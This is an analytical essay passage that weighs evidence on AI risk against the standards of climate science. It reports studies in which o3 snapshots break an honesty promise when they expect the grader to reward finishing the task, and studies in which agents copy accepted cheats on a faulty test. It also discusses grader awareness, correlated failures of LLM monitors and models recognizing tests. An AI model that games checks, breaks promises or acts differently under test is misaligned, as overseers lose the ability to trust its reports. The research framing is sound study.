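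The documents have to describe a conflict between what the grader wants and what someone else wants. Documents in early trials described only one party's wishes. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership then adopted a style that European law supposedly required, reasoning that the leadership must support the law. A model might likewise adopt the grader's preferences because it assumes that users share them.

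Højmark and colleagues applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken early and late in a training run without safety training. In one test, the model could complete its task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
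|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | about 2 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | about 68 |

The late snapshot broke the promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents, so the difference came mainly from leading it to expect that the grader rewards honesty. Its honesty depended heavily on which behavior it expected to score well.

The grader's influence on plain matters of coding style also tended to grow during training, averaged over 14 sets of tasks. The results changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and the leadership.

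Climate scientists have no second Earth to use as a control, but Højmark and colleagues could create controls by training three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one the users and one the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

The o3 figures are little evidence of how the product that OpenAI released behaves, because the snapshots had no safety training. Models can also recognize this kind of test. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the conflict between grader and users as a trap and sided with the users. The safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI ran the study together, so independent replication also matters.

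### Why varied training might favor reward-seeking

Lloyd's argument for greenhouse warming rests partly on laboratory physics, and the nearest equivalent for reward-seeking is a theory of what reinforcement learning strengthens. *Physics of RL* uses a simplified mathematical model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because working out what the grader rewards can help on every kind of task, while a habit suited to one kind helps only with that kind.

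An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model gets 1,000 training updates, each adding 1% to the weight of every strategy that helped. If developers spread the updates evenly over 100 kinds of task, a habit that helps with only one kind gains about 10%, while reward-seeking, which helps with all of them, grows about 21,000-fold. Reward-seeking would then dominate even if it started out 1,000 times rarer than the habit. If all the updates came from the one kind of task the habit helps with, both would grow equally and reward-seeking would stay 1,000 times rarer.

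Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common and tests it on real training runs. The paper predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as reward-seeking.

But doing what people intend is also useful in every kind of task, so varied training alone doesn't favor reward-seeking over good intentions. Reward-seeking has an advantage only where the grader rewards something that people didn't want. The theory therefore depends on flawed graders as well as varied training.

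The theory and the o3 experiment also aren't independent discoveries. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI worked on both, including Alexander Meinke of Apollo, and researchers from Anthropic and Redwood Research also worked on the theory. Shared authors don't make either result wrong, but reward-seeking has no support as clearly independent as the support climate models get from Tyndall's experiments on carbon dioxide, which came a century before the first general circulation model.

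### Tests on other developers' models

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a course project that tried and failed to replicate the o3 result in Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training. One explanation is that Olmo's training was less extensive or less varied than o3's. The theory allows for that, but if it can explain both a positive and a negative result, neither supports it much. Its supporters could make it easier to test by stating in advance how much training, and how varied, should produce the effect in an open model.

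Højmark and colleagues collect some related signs from Anthropic's models. Early snapshots of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated in their written reasoning about what a grader would check. A monitor of the same model's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the instructions nor the reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed an internal representation of the grader in Claude Fable 5, the model's behavior changed and its score fell. Because these methods have different weaknesses, their combined results make it fairly safe to conclude that models from both companies keep track of graders. The results don't show that Claude would side with a grader against its developers.

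Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used the same experimental task to study whether several developers' models would pass a check by exploiting a flaw in it, which is called reward hacking. In 17 preregistered experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and would reject correct code. The instructions forbade cheating, but agents could report the fault. When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. When agents worked in teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

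In Vaid's tests, every OpenAI model and two open models were more likely to cheat after seeing an accepted cheat. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so it had clearly detected the fault. This refutes the claim that all current models copy cheating. It also shows that the setup doesn't force models to cheat, so the other models' results are better evidence about those models. But the difference between companies may not be stable. In an experiment by Hu et al. that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

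Vaid also tested rival explanations, much as Schupbach recommends. Agents might copy an accepted cheat because its acceptance looks like permission, or because the cheat shows them how to get past the faulty test. To separate these explanations, Vaid kept the cheat the same and added one line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Copying fell from 96% to 68%. Agents could still see the method, so it can't explain the fall. But copying remained high, so permission can't be the whole explanation.

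These results don't show that the agents were reward-seeking. An agent that sees a cheat accepted may conclude that the people in charge don't mind cheating, so it may cheat while still trying to do what they want. Højmark and colleagues designed their opposing documents to rule out that inference, but Vaid's experiments had no such control. Together, the two studies support the broader claim that some models break an explicit rule or promise much more readily when they believe the result will be accepted or rewarded.

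Agreement among related climate models counts for little because the models represent the real climate and can share the same errors about it. A language model in one of these experiments is itself an example of what researchers want to know about, so if eight related models cheat, researchers have seen eight examples of cheating. Language models from different companies learn from much of the same public text and go through similar training, which matters when researchers generalize to systems that might be trained differently, or to much more capable ones.

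Parker's question about covering the plausible alternatives applies here. Like climate models, available AI models are an ensemble of opportunity, since companies design them to sell rather than to represent every way of building AI. No one can sample systems that don't exist yet, but outside evaluators can widen the sample of existing ones. For example, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, assessed the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

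### When language models check one another

Shared errors do make agreement weaker evidence when researchers use language models as judges or monitors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) examines this problem in software security, where related models may write code, defend it and look for its flaws. An analysis of about 331,000 programs written by nine models found that at least 62% had security vulnerabilities and that the models made broadly the same mistakes.

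Two checkers can fail together without copying each other, because some cases are hard for both. Ghanem expresses this with a formula from earlier research on software reliability:

chance that a flaw escapes = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance

The covariance measures how far the two rates rise and fall together. Suppose one model puts a flaw in 10% of its programs and another misses 10% of flaws. If the two rates don't vary together, 1% of programs end up with an undetected flaw. If instead both rates are 55% on the hardest tenth of tasks and 5% on the rest, the averages are still 10%, but about 3.3% of programs end up with an undetected flaw.

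Models trained on the same data are likely to make mistakes on the same cases. Goel et al., whom Ghanem cites, found that language models' mistakes are becoming more correlated as the models become more capable. Their measure counts agreement on mistakes and adjusts for chance, so the trend doesn't simply reflect better models giving more right answers. Using a different vendor's model may not help much, because the vendors' models may share training data. Ghanem thinks conventional software analyzers and mathematical proof can restore independence for the kinds of flaw they cover. Nobody has yet directly measured whether models' failures are correlated across writing, defending and testing code.

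The same concern applies to risk assessments. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, includes Claude's review of the company's misalignment assessment. If Claude shares a blind spot with the models under assessment, its approval adds little support for the assessment.

### What reward-seeking implies about catastrophe

Højmark and colleagues argue that reward-seeking is most dangerous where oversight is weakest. When no grader is present, nothing ties the model's behavior to what its developers want, and when the grader is flawed, the model pursues what looks correct over what is correct. In an extreme case, a model might try to take control of the scoring process. A model might also seek approval only to protect some other goal, and would then have no reason to keep behaving well once people could no longer correct it. The experiments can't show whether a model seeks approval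 for this reason or values approval for its own sake.

However, breaking a promise in a programming exercise is very different from taking control of the world. People might be able to control a model that pursues only high scores, as long as they control the scores. The experiments also don't measure whether AI systems could overpower people, or whether people would notice in time to stop them.

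Evidence for one premise can therefore raise the probability of catastrophe only by a limited amount. Suppose someone thinks there is a 40% chance that advanced systems will be reward-seeking, and a 10% chance that reward-seeking systems would lead to catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe by this route is then 4%. If new experiments raise the 40% to 80%, that probability rises to 8%. Even certainty about reward-seeking would raise it only to 10%.

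Reward-seeking also weakens the evidence that a model is safe, since a reward-seeking model may do well on safety tests. Anthropic's assessment that severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely in its models draws on four kinds of evidence:

1. experience with its earlier models
2. experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment
3. the training that these particular models received
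4. direct tests of how they behave

This resembles the way Sherwood and colleagues combined lines of evidence about climate sensitivity, and both approaches are weaker if one mistake can affect several lines. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. If they do, the direct tests and some of the experience with earlier models may be misleading, though the evidence from the training process should be less affected.

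An invented example shows how much it could matter whether findings are independent. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has hidden misalignment. Each of four reassuring findings is certain to occur if the model is safe and has a one in three chance of occurring if it isn't. If the findings are independent, all four together reduce the probability of misalignment to about 0.3%. But if a misaligned model has a 50% chance of recognizing tests well enough to produce all four findings, the probability falls only to about 11%.

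Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the safeguards or training, and considered the report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report, so their agreement is more a check on its reasoning than an independent measurement of the risk.

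A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), drew on much more non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Limited ability is a good reason to think a particular model is safe, but it offers less reassurance about each more capable successor. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) adds that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control.

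### Forecasters who were wrong together

How long limited ability will keep AI systems safe depends on how fast they improve, and forecasters have mostly underestimated that speed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and only slightly.

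| What people predicted | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
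| When AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd had some stake in the result, having argued in 2025 that AI might match people in every area by 2030. But the review also counts against Todd, who had given AI only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

The errors probably had a common cause. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. Other forecasters were using the same short record, so many may have hedged similarly. A thousand survey answers that all rely on one trend are therefore not independent, which resembles what happens when climate modelers tune their models to the same observations.

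The forecasting mistakes did not all go one way, so expecting faster progress would not correct all of them. Todd's forecast that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

These results make it more likely that AI will match or surpass people at most important work, a premise of several arguments for AI risk. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI systems will have the wrong goals or whether people will correct problems in time. A good record of predicting mathematical progress also doesn't show that a forecaster can predict catastrophes.

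### How the evidence compares with climate science

The table applies the four tests from the climate debate to the claim about reward-seeking, the claim that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, and the claim that the risk is low.

| Test | Training can produce reward-seeking | AI will probably cause a catastrophe | The risk from AI is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence cover the plausible alternatives? (Parker) | Partly. Researchers have tested a few models, trained in similar ways | No. Nobody can test systems that don't exist yet | No, for the same reason |
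| Is agreement more probable if the claim is true? (Dethier) | Yes, but one attempt to replicate it failed | Somewhat. Many of the people who agree learned the same arguments | Somewhat. People who expected slow progress were wrong together |
| Has anyone ruled out a named rival? (Schupbach) | Yes. Opposing documents make it unlikely that models follow the grader only to please users | No. People may still correct problems in time | No. AI may have caused no catastrophe only because it is still too weak |
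| Does the mechanism have separate support? (Lloyd) | Partly, from simplified models and a new framework | Only for early steps, such as gaining the wrong goals | Partly, because other technologies spread slowly |

There is a strong case that the comparison with climate science fails for claims about AI catastrophe. Every climate model has to conserve energy, while no comparable law limits what a trained AI system will do. Thermometer records cover more than a century, and ice cores and sediments extend the evidence much further back. Capable AI agents have existed for only a few years, and developers replace them every few months, so an observation can be out of date before anyone repeats it. An AI system may also behave differently when it recognizes a test, a problem that doesn't arise when scientists measure how carbon dioxide absorbs heat.

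Scientists can check a climate model against an ice age, but they have no past AI takeover to check a theory against. All the support for the last steps of the argument for AI risk therefore has to come from evidence about other things, such as how today's AI models behave and how institutions respond to competition.

The comparison works better for narrower claims. AI researchers have an advantage over climate scientists here, because they can experiment on the systems themselves. They could repeat the o3 experiment on many more models, vary how much training each one received, and find out when reward-seeking appears. Claims about the effects of particular kinds of training could then gain support much as claims about individual climate feedbacks have. A well-measured tendency in AI systems would be useful even if the overall risk also depends on other things, just as a well-measured feedback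 is useful even though ECS also depends on others.

### Skeptics' arguments under the same tests

To show that the overall risk is low, skeptics have to show that each serious route to catastrophe is unlikely, including routes that nobody has described yet. Thorstad and Gallow criticize arguments about power-seeking, but their objections don't rule out misuse or a gradual loss of human influence.

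In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) restate a more general reason for skepticism, their view that AI will change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. The history of those technologies supports this argument with evidence from outside AI. AI's small effects on output and employment so far also fit it, even though AI's abilities have grown faster than most people expected. But slow effects on the whole economy don't rule out a dangerous system inside one company, or an attack by a few early adopters.

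The lack of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence about AI risk, because people who worry about the risk and people who doubt it would both expect it. If AI becomes dangerous only when it is much more capable than today's systems, nothing catastrophic should have happened yet.

When Thorstad tested GPT-4o with a plan to cure cancer by giving everyone tumors, the model rejected the plan, but it may have only learned that this was the approved answer. To find out, researchers would have to change what the model believes its grader rewards, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, and see whether it still rejects the plan.
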